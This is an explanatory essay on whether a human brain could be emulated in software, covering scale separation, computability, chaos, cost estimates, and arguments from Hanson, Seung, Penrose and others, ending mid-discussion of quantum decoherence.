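# Can biological computation be emulated in software? Molecular complexity and the limits of brain simulation

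## What it means to emulate a brain in software

Whole-brain emulation is the proposal to reproduce a particular brain in software. Researchers would scan the brain's structure in detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model so that it behaves essentially as the original would. Science fiction usually calls this "uploading". Nobody has done it for a human or a mouse, and the existing models of worms and flies reproduce only some of what those animals do. Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a report that followed a 2007 workshop in Oxford. The report lists the capabilities emulation would need and the assumptions behind it.

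Some people think a software model of the brain's cells and their connections would be enough to emulate a brain. Others think the molecules inside those cells do something that a program cannot copy, or could copy only with an impractical amount of computation.

### The parts of a brain

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, cells that specialise in passing on signals. Each has branches (dendrites), where most signals arrive, and a long fibre (the axon), along which signals leave. A neuron keeps its interior at a slightly negative voltage relative to the fluid outside. Incoming signals raise or lower that voltage, and if it rises past a threshold, the cell fires. The voltage shoots up and drops back within about a millisecond, and this pulse, called a spike, travels along the axon. A given cell's spikes are much alike, so many models keep only their timing.

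Spikes affect other neurons through synapses, the junctions between cells. At most synapses, the sending cell releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter into a narrow gap. The neurotransmitter binds to receptors on the receiving cell, which slightly changes that cell's voltage. Synapses strengthen and weaken with use, and most neuroscientists think memory depends largely on those changes.

The number of synapses in the human brain is known only roughly. Nautilus' *Your Brain Is on the Brink of Chaos* gives 10,000 connections per neuron, or nearly a quadrillion (10^15) in all. Mapped tissue suggests fewer. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, or some 4,400 per neuron. A few hundred trillion is a fair guess for a human, though it could easily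 be off by a factor of three.

The level below the cell is molecular. Ion channels are proteins that form pores in the neuron's membrane. They open and close in response to voltage or chemicals, letting through charged atoms such as sodium and potassium. A neuron spikes when many sodium channels open together, followed by potassium channels. Receptors and much of the machinery that releases neurotransmitter are also proteins. A single neuron contains billions of protein molecules and keeps replacing them. Their behaviour is partly random. According to *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (Nolte, Reimann and colleagues, 2019), a spike at one kind of cortical synapse triggers neurotransmitter release about half the time in a slice of tissue and perhaps a tenth of the time in a living animal.

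### Simulation and emulation

In computing, an emulator lets one machine run another's software, as when a laptop runs a game written for a 1980s console. The emulator reproduces the old machine's processor and memory, and how each state of the memory leads to the next. It leaves out the currents in the transistors because the game does not depend on them. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the word to brains, using "emulation" for a model that matches a system's internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description. They call a model that matches the system's outward results a "simulation".

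A footnote in their report gives a formal version. Let the state x(t) be everything about the system at time t that matters for what happens next. Let I be the input and O the output. An update rule f produces the next state, and a second rule g produces the output:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))  and  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X, update rule F and output rule G, simulates the original if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. (The footnote's wording concerns outputs, but its inequality bounds the gap between the states.) It emulates the original if, in addition, F is the same rule as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Without the relabelling, no computer could qualify, because a computer stores a neuron's voltage as a string of bits.

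Suppose a cell fires on every third pulse it receives. Its state is a count that runs 0, 1, 2 and returns to 0 when the cell fires. A program that keeps the same count emulates the cell, even if it labels the three states red, green and blue. Another program might instead store the right response to every input pattern up to twenty time steps long. The two programs would give the same outputs for twenty steps, but the second keeps no count and has no stored response for step twenty-one.

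Zanichelli and colleagues keep the distinction but add that an emulation implements the same causal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", so that it behaves like the original for the same underlying reasons. Because the level is chosen, a model can be an emulation at the level of neurons and still leave out proteins entirely. Whether that is good enough depends on scale separation, meaning whether one can predict the brain's large-scale behaviour without tracking the smaller scale.

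Their example is a large language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But a diary contains far less information than is needed to specify the state of the writer's brain. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely generate a plausible but invented answer. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory if the brain had kept a trace of it, and otherwise report having no such memory. Like the table of responses, the diary model does well on the kind of material it was built from, but this is not evidence of how it would do on other material.

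### What "computable" promises

When asked whether a program could carry out a brain's update rule at all, people often cite the Church-Turing thesis, named after the mathematicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing. The thesis is that a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by rote with pencil and paper. A Turing machine, which Turing described in 1936, is an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, following a finite list of instructions. A function is Turing-computable if such a machine, given unlimited time and tape, can work out its values to any required precision. The evidence for the thesis is strong. Several mathematicians defined calculation in quite different ways, and their definitions all turned out to cover the same functions.

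The Church–Turing thesis is a claim about human clerks, and a brain may not do what a clerk does. The philosopher John Searle thought Church's thesis made it obvious that a computer could simulate the brain's operations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes a similar passage and objects that Church's and Turing's arguments don't support it. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, found the same fault in the best-known arguments that use the thesis to support the view that inner computations explain the mind.

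Brain emulation depends on a claim about physics. The physical Church-Turing thesis is that every function a physical system can compute is Turing-computable. A stronger version covers every finite physical system, whether or not it computes anything. Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, first stated this version as a principle of perfect simulation. He pointed out that classical physics and Turing machines do not satisfy it in that form, because classical quantities vary continuously and a Turing machine works in discrete steps. The usual wording now is that a Turing machine can simulate any finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy.

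The bolder version is more useful for brains because it does not require the brain to be a computer. Programs model rivers and planetary systems, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* points out, this does not mean that rivers compute.

Nobody knows whether this thesis is true. Mathematicians have found a solution of the ordinary wave equation that starts from computable conditions and becomes uncomputable, but whether those starting conditions could occur in nature is an open question. In *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Copeland and Shagrir (2019) considered an even stronger version, which covers every physical aspect of every system's behaviour. They knew of "not a shred of evidence" that it is false in the actual universe, but thought it premature to assert that it is true.

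Even if the thesis is true, it guarantees little in practice, because the definition of "computable" allows unlimited time and memory. An exact quantum description of n interacting two-state particles generally takes about 2^n numbers. For 300 particles, that is more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. The problem is computable in Turing's sense, but no ordinary computer will ever solve it by brute force. Many quantum processes are so slow to simulate on conventional machines that "they may as well be impossible" (Quanta Magazine, 2015). Under the "extended" Church-Turing thesis, an ordinary computer can efficiently imitate any reasonable computing device, but quantum computers may be a counterexample.

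### Counting the cost

Researchers usually state the computing power needed to run a brain model in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where an operation is an addition, multiplication or similar calculation on decimal numbers. To estimate it, they count the operations needed to update one neuron and its synapses by one small time step, then multiply by the number of time steps per second and the number of neurons.

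Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing power needed to emulate a mouse brain, using model neurons that are either single points or chains of five compartments. They estimate that each neuron needs 0.3 to 4 million FLOP/s. For the mouse's roughly 70 million neurons, their total is around 0.1 petaFLOP/s, or 10^14 operations per second. A single Blackwell Ultra, one of Nvidia's AI chips, can do arithmetic that fast, but it has only 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one to two terabytes. The FLOP/s estimate also assumes that the emulation runs in real time. A machine with enough memory and a hundredth of the speed could run the same emulation a hundred times slower.

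### Chaos and the softer standard

No model, however detailed, is likely to predict exactly what a given brain will do next week. In a chaotic system, small differences grow by a roughly constant factor in each interval of time, until two nearly identical starting states have led to very different ones. More precise measurement delays this divergence only briefly. If errors grow tenfold every 20 milliseconds, for example, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely delays it by only 60 milliseconds. Some starting error always remains, because no instrument measures a voltage to infinitely many digits.

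Sandberg and Bostrom note that three connected neurons can be enough to produce chaos, and the cortex is probably chaotic too. Nolte and colleagues used a detailed model of a small piece of rat cortex, with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses. They saved the model's complete state at one instant and restarted it twice from there, changing only the random numbers that represented molecular noise. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in unrelated runs. When the team made the model fully deterministic and added one spike to one neuron, the runs still diverged, but more slowly.

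That was a model, but experiments on living cortex fit with it. Monteforte and Wolf (2012), in *Dynamic Flux Tubes Form Reservoirs of Stability in Neuronal Circuits*, cite an earlier argument that a single extra spike can set off a cascade that soon scrambles the network's detailed state. *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex* reports that when one neuron in an awake mouse was made to fire extra spikes, the effect spread rapidly through the surrounding network.

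No simulation of a brain could meet the strict definition, because its state would drift from the brain's until the difference exceeded any tolerance. The brain itself would fail the same test. If a brain were returned to exactly the state it was in this morning, molecular noise would make its activity unfold differently, but it would still be the same person, with the same memories and habits. Nolte and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. Their model was chaotic, but it still responded to sensory input with spikes reliable to the millisecond.

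Sandberg and Bostrom therefore tentatively suggest a softer standard, that errors in the model and its parameters should be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation will diverge from the original, but it will behave in a way that the original might have. This standard needs to be applied with care because modelling errors, unlike random noise, may all push in the same direction. If a model makes every synapse slightly too strong, each error could be well below the noise and the whole network could still drift into activity that no healthy brain would produce.

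### Degrees of success

How close does an emulation have to come? Sandberg and Bostrom set out a ladder of criteria.

| Level | Name | What would count |
|---|---|---|
| 1a | Parts list | An inventory of every kind of object at a given size scale, with its properties and interactions |
| 1b | Complete scan | A high-resolution 3D scan of an entire brain |
| 2 | Brain database | Scan and parts list joined, so that each object in the brain has an entry |
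| 3 | Functional brain emulation | A running model with basic activity typical of the species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness |
| 4 | Species-generic brain emulation | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of the species |
| 5 | Individual brain emulation | Activity more like that of one particular brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |

The levels up to 2 are collections of data, and nothing runs until level 3. A level 4 emulation of a human would be some sort of person, but not a particular individual. Level 5 requires the emulation to resemble one particular brain more than any other. Taken alone, this is a fairly loose standard, since even a mediocre copy might meet it. For an animal, Sandberg and Bostrom propose that someone familiar with it should be able to recognise it in the emulation.

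They place three more criteria above these: filling a human social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. They mostly leave those aside as too poorly understood. Researchers have yet to agree on how to test even the lower levels, and Zanichelli and colleagues count the lack of standard evaluation criteria among the field's main problems.

### Four meanings of "cannot"

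The claim that a brain "cannot be emulated" conflates several objections, and evidence for one may be irrelevant to the others.

The claim that software cannot emulate a brain may mean that the brain does something no Turing machine can compute, in which case faster hardware would not help. An uncomputable process in the brain would support this objection only if it affected what the brain does. Sandberg and Bostrom assume only that no uncomputable process has such an effect.

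The claim that a brain cannot be emulated in software may also mean that the program exists in principle but needs too much computing power to run. Whether it does depends on the machine and the level of detail. A model that follows every molecule needs vastly more computing power than one that follows every neuron, so the molecular model's requirements matter only if the brain's behaviour depends on its molecules.

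A third objection is that nobody could obtain the data an emulation needs, even if computers might be powerful enough to run it. The methods that map synapses destroy the tissue, and the standard one, electron microscopy, reveals little about which receptors and ion channels are present. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no method has yet captured every spike from more than 90 percent of the neurons in a living animal's brain at once, in any species. The problem is most serious for level 5, the emulation of a particular brain, because an emulation of a generic brain could combine measurements from many individuals.

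The remaining objection is that an emulation could run and behave exactly as the person would, yet have no mind. Searle held that a computer could simulate the brain's operations, but that running the program would not be enough for understanding because a program only manipulates symbols by their form. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain* makes a related distinction between a simulation, which shares a mathematical structure with the brain, and a duplicate, which also shares the relevant physical properties and causal processes. An emulation on an ordinary computer is a simulation in this sense. It reproduces the pattern of causes in a neuron, but represents the voltage across the membrane as a number. Observing the emulation's behavior could not settle whether this difference matters, since both sides of the dispute already agree that it would behave correctly.

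## The view that neurons and synapses are enough

Most people who expect brain emulation to work think that a model doesn't need to simulate individual molecules. It would represent each neuron's electrical behaviour and the synapses between neurons, and summarise the underlying chemistry. Few of them think that neurons and synapses alone would be enough. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, notes that no official list of essential parts exists, and proposes a minimum that also includes hormones, some non-neuronal cells and the way activity rewires the brain.

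### What the argument assumes

The case starts from the idea that a brain consists of parts that respond to their neighbours according to local rules. If researchers know the parts, their arrangement and the rules, a program can apply the rules over and over, and the brain's behaviour should emerge just as it does in the skull. Sandberg and Bostrom list six assumptions behind this:

- Computability: if anything in the brain is uncomputable, it has no relevant effect on behaviour.
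- Non-organicism: knowing the parts and their interactions is enough, without understanding the whole.
- Scale separation: somewhere between atoms and the whole brain, there is a level below which a model can ignore the details.
- Component tractability: scientists can understand the parts at that level well enough to model them accurately.
- Simulation tractability: a computer that someone could actually build can run the model.
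- Brain-centredness: the model needs only the brain and some parts of the body.

Non-organicism matters because neuroscientists cannot yet explain how the brain does most of what it does. If emulation required that explanation, it might not be possible for a very long time. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation requires knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals, but not why it is organised that way. Suppose the brain joins the separate features of a concept by making groups of neurons oscillate together. An accurate model of those neurons would oscillate too, even if its builders did not know the theory. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that emulation needs some understanding of function, since researchers have to decide which data to collect and recognise whether the running model is working properly.

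The assumption of brain-centredness is less of a worry. The human spinal cord learns, so an emulation without its own cord would lose some control over its body. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an emulated brain might adapt to a generic cord, though it could spend months almost paralysed, like a patient in rehabilitation. The cord has about 13.5 million neurons, so adding the person's own would hardly increase the size of the model. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who took part in the 2007 workshop, told MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) in 2014 that he found brain-centredness an odd assumption to list at all. He sees how much of the body to include as a choice that has little bearing on whether emulation is feasible.

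### Scale separation

The view that neurons and synapses are enough depends mostly on scale separation, which can arise when a system's large or slow processes differ from its small or fast ones by orders of magnitude in size, duration or energy. Sandberg and Bostrom give the laser as one example. Huge numbers of atoms in a laser interact with an oscillating electromagnetic field, but a physicist can predict how the laser's modes (its patterns of light) grow and fade using equations that contain only the modes. Logic circuits also have scale separation. They respond only to whether a voltage is high or low, so a console emulator can leave out the currents in the transistors.

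A turbulent fluid lacks this gap. Large swirls, called eddies, break up into ever smaller ones, and eddies of many sizes influence one another. Engineers still routinely estimate the average drag on a wing with models that only approximate the smallest eddies, though they cannot predict where each eddy will go. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore go too far when they say that large-scale prediction without this gap is impossible unless the entire microscale is simulated. If brains are somewhat like turbulent fluids, a coarse model might still predict their typical behaviour, even while getting every particular moment wrong.

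Small events in the brain may have large effects. Sandberg and Bostrom cite Houweling and Brecht, who found that stimulating a single neuron could influence an animal's sensory decision. This counts against models that lump neurons together. It is less of a problem for a model that includes every neuron, unless the model must also track the individual molecular events that determine whether a neuron fires.

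One possible cut-off is at the synapse, where a model could replace the chemistry with a simpler description of how the synapse passes on signals and changes strength. Another is between single molecules and concentrations. Chemists usually calculate reaction rates from concentrations, without following each molecule, and this works well when there are many molecules. If a small volume holds N independently moving molecules on average, the number fluctuates by about √N. That is 0.1 percent for a million molecules, which a model can usually ignore, but 10 percent for a hundred, so a model of a small synapse may have to add random variation of the right size. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention a cut-off above the neuron, at minicolumns (narrow vertical groups of cortical cells), but think it less likely.

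They accept that whole-brain emulation would be infeasible if someone showed that the brain has no such scale. Whatever level a model used, processes below that level would keep affecting it in ways the model's rules didn't cover. The model might still reproduce particular phenomena, but not the causal structure of the whole brain.

This is a real concession, but it would apply only in unlikely circumstances. Sandberg and Bostrom think a cut-off at the atomic scale is likely if there is none higher up, and emulation would then still be possible in principle. A more realistic danger is that the cut-off exists but at such a small scale that no computer could run the model. In that case, the assumption of simulation tractability would be false even though scale separation holds.

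### How far down the model has to go

Sandberg and Bostrom use an eleven-level scale, adapted from one that the neuroscientist John Fiala presented at the 2007 workshop. From level 4 on, each level includes everything in the previous level and adds to it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1 | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
| 2 | Brain regions and the connections between them |
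| 3 | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neurons and the changing states of their synapses |
| 5 | Ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron |
| 6 | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites (small molecules involved in the cell's chemistry) |
| 7 | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes |
| 9 | Locations of those complexes inside the cell |
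| 10 | Random behaviour of single molecules |
| 11 | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Simulating the brain at a level lower in the table takes more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. The mechanics of molecules is fairly well understood, whereas nobody could write down what a whole brain region computes.

The consensus in an informal poll at the workshop was that emulation would need levels 4 to 6. Two participants were more hopeful about less detailed models. Two others thought that parts of the brain might need levels 8 to 9, at least at first, but that a mature emulation could mostly run at levels 4 to 5. Fiala argued that level 4 was the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain. He thought a full account would probably need at least level 6, because ion channels, second messengers (molecules that relay signals inside a cell),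 protein changes and the random release of neurotransmitter all contribute to what a neuron computes.

The poll deserves only modest weight. Sandberg and Bostrom thank thirteen participants by name, including three philosophers and an economist, and people who attend a workshop on brain emulation are probably more optimistic about it than most.

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) reports a much larger survey, of 312 neuroscientists, on the narrower question of what long-term memory consists of. Of these, 70.5 percent agreed that it consists mainly of lasting changes in connectivity and synaptic strength, rather than molecular or subcellular details. But a majority also said that recovering a memory from a preserved brain would, in at least some cases, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules.

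Those answers don't necessarily contradict each other. If the strength of a synapse depends on how many receptors it has, researchers might need to count the receptors to find the strength, but the model could then store it as a single number. Koene similarly expects that researchers will often need measurements more detailed than the model itself to set its parameters.

The respondents were divided on whether emulation would work. Their median estimate was a 40 percent chance that a preserved brain's structure, combined with recordings from other members of the species, could in theory yield an emulation with the original's long-term memories. With recordings from the same individual, the median rose to 62 percent. Only 7 percent of the conference attendees and 12 percent of the memory specialists the team contacted responded, so these numbers are a rough guide to opinion in the field.

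More recent definitions include more biology. Zanichelli and colleagues count a model as a minimal brain emulation only if it has a complete and verified connectome, diverse cell types, neurons divided into compartments, and synapses that grow and disappear. They also require interacting systems of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that change how whole populations of neurons respond. An ordinary spiking network at level 4 would not meet this definition. Zanichelli and colleagues still call the question of which details matter unresolved and strictly empirical.

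Some neuroscientists think the usual lists still leave out too much. In Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), the cellular neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that earlier speakers had overlooked glia, the non-neuronal cells that he put at 80 percent of the cells in the cortex. He also said that computational models of glia were lacking. Sandberg and Bostrom had considered glia in 2008. If glia process information in fine detail, an emulation would need at least ten times the storage, but computation would increase much less because glial signals take seconds.

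Proponents of this view treat most complications as more parts to add to the model. This is a reasonable response to any one discovery, but it makes the general view hard to refute. A newly found mechanism counts against the view only if nobody can model the mechanism, or if the additions make the model too large to run.

### Brains as signal processors

In *Signal Mappers Decouple* (Overcoming Bias), the economist Robin Hanson, who also attended the 2007 workshop, gives a general reason to expect the brain to have a convenient cut-off. A signal processor is a system that maintains a particular relation between its inputs and outputs. Any physical signal processor has far more degrees of freedom (independent ways in which its state can vary) than its signals use. If all of them affected the output, every knock or change of temperature would disturb it. A working signal processor must therefore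 keep its signals largely separate from everything else going on inside it.

Evolution has put brains under heavy pressure to process signals, so Hanson expects brains to have this separation too. Weather did not evolve to process signals, so he thinks the difficulty of forecasting it is weak evidence about brains. He points out that people still function after a blow to the head, and that many can do their jobs on moderate doses of drugs that interfere with neurotransmitters. His standard of success is also fairly low, because he wants emulations that could replace human workers, and an emulation equivalent to a person on mild drugs would be good enough for that.

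Koene gives some physiological support for this, saying that brains make themselves more predictable by sending spikes in bursts, coordinating them with oscillations, and using redundant groups of neurons. Bursts and redundancy can make a message reliable even though the molecules that carry it are not. Suppose that each spike has a one in ten chance of crossing a synapse, roughly the figure Nolte and colleagues give for one kind of connection in a living animal. If ten neurons carry the same message and each fires five spikes, an average of five spikes will get through, and the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9^50, or 99.5 percent, assuming that the failures are independent.

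Lee (2011), in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, disputed another of Hanson's examples, the 200,000 people who then had artificial ears. Engineers had known for more than a century how to turn sound into electrical signals, so they could build a replacement without copying an ear. Nobody has a similar specification for a brain. Hanson replied that he needs a signal-processing model of each type of cell, not of the whole brain. That answers the objection, but it also makes the artificial ear weak evidence for his method, because nobody made one by scanning an ear and modelling its cells.

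Lee also argued that computers are easy to emulate because engineers prefer systems they can reason about, whereas natural selection does not favour such systems. He offered protein folding as a warning. Biologists knew the components and much of the chemistry, yet he thought computers were unlikely to predict the shape of an arbitrary protein within our lifetimes. The example is weaker now, because in 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods could measure them. However, AlphaFold learned from known structures and related sequences rather than simulating the physical process of folding. It showed that a natural system can be far more predictable than it looks, but not that anyone could have made those predictions by modelling the parts.

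The bigger gap in Hanson's argument is that he doesn't identify the signals. He says himself that nobody knows how many of the brain's variables matter, only that they must be a tiny fraction of the total. Some of the ones that matter could be molecular. If a chemical change inside a neuron stores part of a memory, that change is one of the signals, and an emulation has to include it. Drugs show that the brain can tolerate some chemical changes but not others. People can work after a strong coffee, but a modest dose of anaesthetic acting on particular receptors will knock them out.

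The physicist Richard Jones similarly argued that the basic unit of biological information processing is the molecule. In Overcoming Bias' *Reply to Jones on Ems*, Hanson answered that one could say the same of muscles, lungs or blood, and that people have built working replacements for key organs without modelling their molecules. But it is much easier to specify what a lung has to do than what a brain has to do.

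### Neurons come in types

Even if a neuron's signals are simple, each of the brain's 86 billion neurons might need a different model. The neuroscientist Sebastian Seung discusses this problem in *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, a Scientific American excerpt from one of his books. Every neuron has its own arrangement of ion channels, so each could in principle behave differently, and researchers would then learn nothing about one neuron by measuring another.

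Seung's solution relies on neurons falling into types. Neurons of the same type generally have similar electrical behaviour, presumably because they distribute their ion channels in similar ways. Scientists could therefore catalogue the types, model each one, and use that model for every neuron of the type, much as an electronics engineer assumes that all resistors obey the same law. Different people's emulations could share these models, and the connectome would make each person unique.

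The roundworm *C. elegans* is an exception. Its roughly 300 neurons belong to about 100 types, so nearly every left-right pair of neurons needs its own model. Most of the neurons do not spike. Koene compares them to 302 separate brain regions and thinks the fruit fly is a better small-scale test. If Seung and Koene are right, failing to emulate a worm from its connectome is weaker evidence about emulating humans than it seems. That conclusion also suits supporters of emulation, since the worm was the first animal to have its connectome mapped.

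This view's weak point is its assumption that neurons of one type are interchangeable. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list several ways the brain might store memories, including lasting changes in a neuron's ion channels that make it fire more or less readily. If that mechanism matters, two neurons of the same type could differ because of what a person has learned. The connectome would then miss part of what makes that person unique, and researchers would have to measure individual neurons or infer their properties from molecular labels.

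Seung worries instead that neurotransmitter can leak out of a synapse and affect distant neurons, because a connectome does not show those interactions. He thinks simple models might cover some of them. If the interactions proved critical and too complicated for such models, he says, modellers might have to model the brain down to its atoms, which he considers almost beyond imagining. But there are several levels of detail in between. For instance, a model could track the concentration of leaked neurotransmitter in small volumes of the space between cells.

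### What experiments could settle

Sandberg and Bostrom's case relies on very few philosophical assumptions if the goal is only to reproduce behaviour. They call physicalism, the view that everything depends on the physical, convenient but not necessary. To claim that an emulation would also have a mind, they need multiple realisability, the claim that different physical materials can produce the same mental state. They think a sufficiently successful emulation would be persuasive evidence for multiple realisability. Such an emulation would probably not persuade Searle, whose objection already allows for an emulation that behaves correctly.

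Computability is harder to classify. It is a claim about the physical world, but no finite set of measurements can show that a process is uncomputable, because some program can always reproduce a finite list of numbers. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that if the brain relied on uncomputable processes, emulations would show major discrepancies. They might, but omitting a type of receptor could have the same effect, so researchers would have to rule out many ordinary mistakes before attributing the discrepancies to uncomputability.

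The other assumptions can be tested more directly. Koene complained that the 2008 report was not really a roadmap, because it concentrated on scanning the brain's structure and neglected system identification, which means working out what an unknown component does from its inputs and outputs. His main example is Ted Berger's work on a prosthesis for the hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Berger's models use the timing of incoming spikes to calculate the outgoing ones, without representing the chemistry in between. Koene takes this as a sign that spike timing will often be enough. He suspects that emulations will mix levels of detail, using more wherever a simple model fails.

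Researchers need an agreed standard to know when a model has failed. In 2009 the IBM researcher Dharmendra Modha announced a simulation of a cat brain. Henry Markram, who ran the rival Blue Brain project, wrote to IBM calling the simulation a scam because its neurons were too simple. Blue Brain's neurons were far more realistic, but as Seung points out, the project had no well-defined criterion for success either. It also lacked a cortical connectome and connected its neurons by a statistical rule.

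Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose large batteries of tests for choosing an emulation's level of detail. They assume that emulation is feasible, so their paper is not evidence that it will work. Some tests would compare the model's neural activity with the brain's, including firing rates, the intervals between spikes and responses to stimulation. Others would compare thinking and behaviour, using mazes, memory tasks, vocabulary tests and questions about personal memories. The emulation should match the original's performance rather than score as high as possible, so an emulation of a dyslexic person should be dyslexic.

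Researchers could then run two versions of a model that differ in one respect and see whether the results change. The time step is a simple case. Halving it roughly doubles the computation, but if it is too long, the model's neurons start firing in artificial synchrony. That effect fades as the step gets shorter, so modellers can look for the point where shortening it further makes no difference. They can do much the same with the number of compartments in each neuron. Linssen and Koene find the cellular level plausible at first sight, but do not think anyone can know the right level in advance.

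Removing details one at a time could still mislead. Linssen and Koene cite genetic studies linking hundreds of places in the genome to intelligence test scores, each with a tiny effect. Molecular details might likewise seem dispensable individually but matter a great deal together. Comparing two models also cannot reveal a mechanism missing from both, so researchers need to check the models against living brains too. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive battery of tests necessary but not sufficient.

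Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, fruit flies and larval zebrafish. Researchers would collect structural, functional and molecular data from the same individual animals and use models of those animals to find out which details are essential. If they could discard most of the molecular data without making the models worse, that would be good evidence for the neuron-level view in those species, though mammals would still need their own tests.

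## The view that living systems do what no program can

Some critics of emulation think a living brain does something that no program can reproduce, however detailed the program is. The physicist Roger Penrose based his argument for this on mathematical logic, and the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen based his on how organisms maintain themselves. Others point to the complexity of natural systems or the fact that nobody designed them.

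Programs already simulate a bacterium and the weather with some success, so the two are useful test cases for arguments that living systems do what no program can. In 2012 Jonathan Karr, Markus Covert and their colleagues published a model of *Mycoplasma genitalium* that included all 525 of the bacterium's genes. It correctly predicted whether the cell could survive without a particular gene about 79 percent of the time. Weather services run models of the whole atmosphere several times a day. Any argument that implies such models cannot exist is therefore mistaken. An argument that implies only that they are imperfect may be sound, but a brain emulation could be imperfect in the same way and still work.

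### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms with mechanical rules for deriving theorems. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. For any formal system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about numbers, G(F), that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F is consistent, it cannot prove G(F), so G(F) is true. Programs can generate the theorems of a formal system, so this also limits what programs can prove.

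The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that minds therefore cannot be machines. Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). In outline, it goes like this:

1. Suppose that a formal system F captures every method a mathematician can use to establish mathematical truths.
2. If F is consistent, G(F) is true but F cannot prove it.
3. The mathematician can see that F is consistent, and therefore that G(F) is true.
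4. The mathematician has now established something that F cannot, so F did not capture all the mathematician's methods.

Penrose concluded that no program can reproduce mathematical understanding. Since mathematicians' brains are physical, he inferred that some physical process in them must be uncomputable.

The weak point is the claim that the mathematician can see that F is consistent. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so if a mathematician's methods amounted to such a system F, they could not establish that F is consistent. The mathematician could show only that G(F) is true if F is consistent, and F can prove that too. The philosopher Hilary Putnam added that a program capturing a mathematician's abilities might be too long for anyone to understand, let alone check.

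Penrose thought mathematicians had good reason to trust their methods, since they can check one another's proofs and correct mistakes. But trusting a system does not prove it consistent. Gottlob Frege trusted his axioms for arithmetic until 1902, when Bertrand Russell pointed out that they led to a contradiction. An emulated mathematician would make mistakes too, and Alan Turing noted in 1947 that Gödel's result does not limit machines that are allowed to be wrong. Gödel himself was more cautious than Penrose, concluding that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or there are problems in arithmetic that no human could ever solve.

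Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, cite Penrose in support of their claim that mathematical insight is not algorithmic. They also quote Andrew Wiles, who compared proving Fermat's last theorem to stumbling around a dark room until he found the light switch. His comparison describes well what discovery feels like, but it is not evidence about what goes on in the brain, because it would equally fit a program that searched blindly for a long time and then found the decisive step.

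If Penrose's argument worked, it would show that something in the brain is uncomputable. But it would apply directly only to creatures that do mathematics, so it gives no reason to think that a mouse or a bacterium cannot be simulated.

### Quantum effects in microtubules

Penrose still needed a physical process that no program can simulate. Known physics has no clear example, so he proposed a new one. A quantum system can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, but a measurement always finds one of them. Penrose suggested that gravity causes superpositions to collapse into a single state, and that the outcome of the collapse is uncomputable. In the 1990s he and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff proposed that this happens in microtubules, hollow protein cylinders that help cells keep their shape. On their theory, microtubules act as quantum computers until gravity collapses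 their states, and the collapses produce consciousness.

The two halves of the theory have different consequences for emulation. If the brain were just a quantum computer, its activity would still be Turing-computable, because quantum computers can compute only what ordinary ones can, though they do some of it much faster. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore treat a quantum brain as one that would require a quantum computer to emulate. An ordinary computer might even be enough if each quantum state involved only a few particles. Suppose each neuron contained 20 two-state particles in a joint quantum state, isolated from every other neuron. Describing them would take 2^20, or about a million, numbers per neuron and about 10^17 for the whole brain. That would require a huge amount of memory, but a tiny fraction of what 300 particles sharing one state would need. Only the other half of the theory,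 the uncomputable collapse, would make emulation impossible even on a quantum computer.

Most physicists who object to the theory doubt that a warm, wet brain could sustain a superposition for long enough. When a particle is in two places at once, any collision that reveals its position effectively destroys the superposition, a process called decoherence. In *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, Tegmark (1999) estimated how long decoherence would take in the brain.

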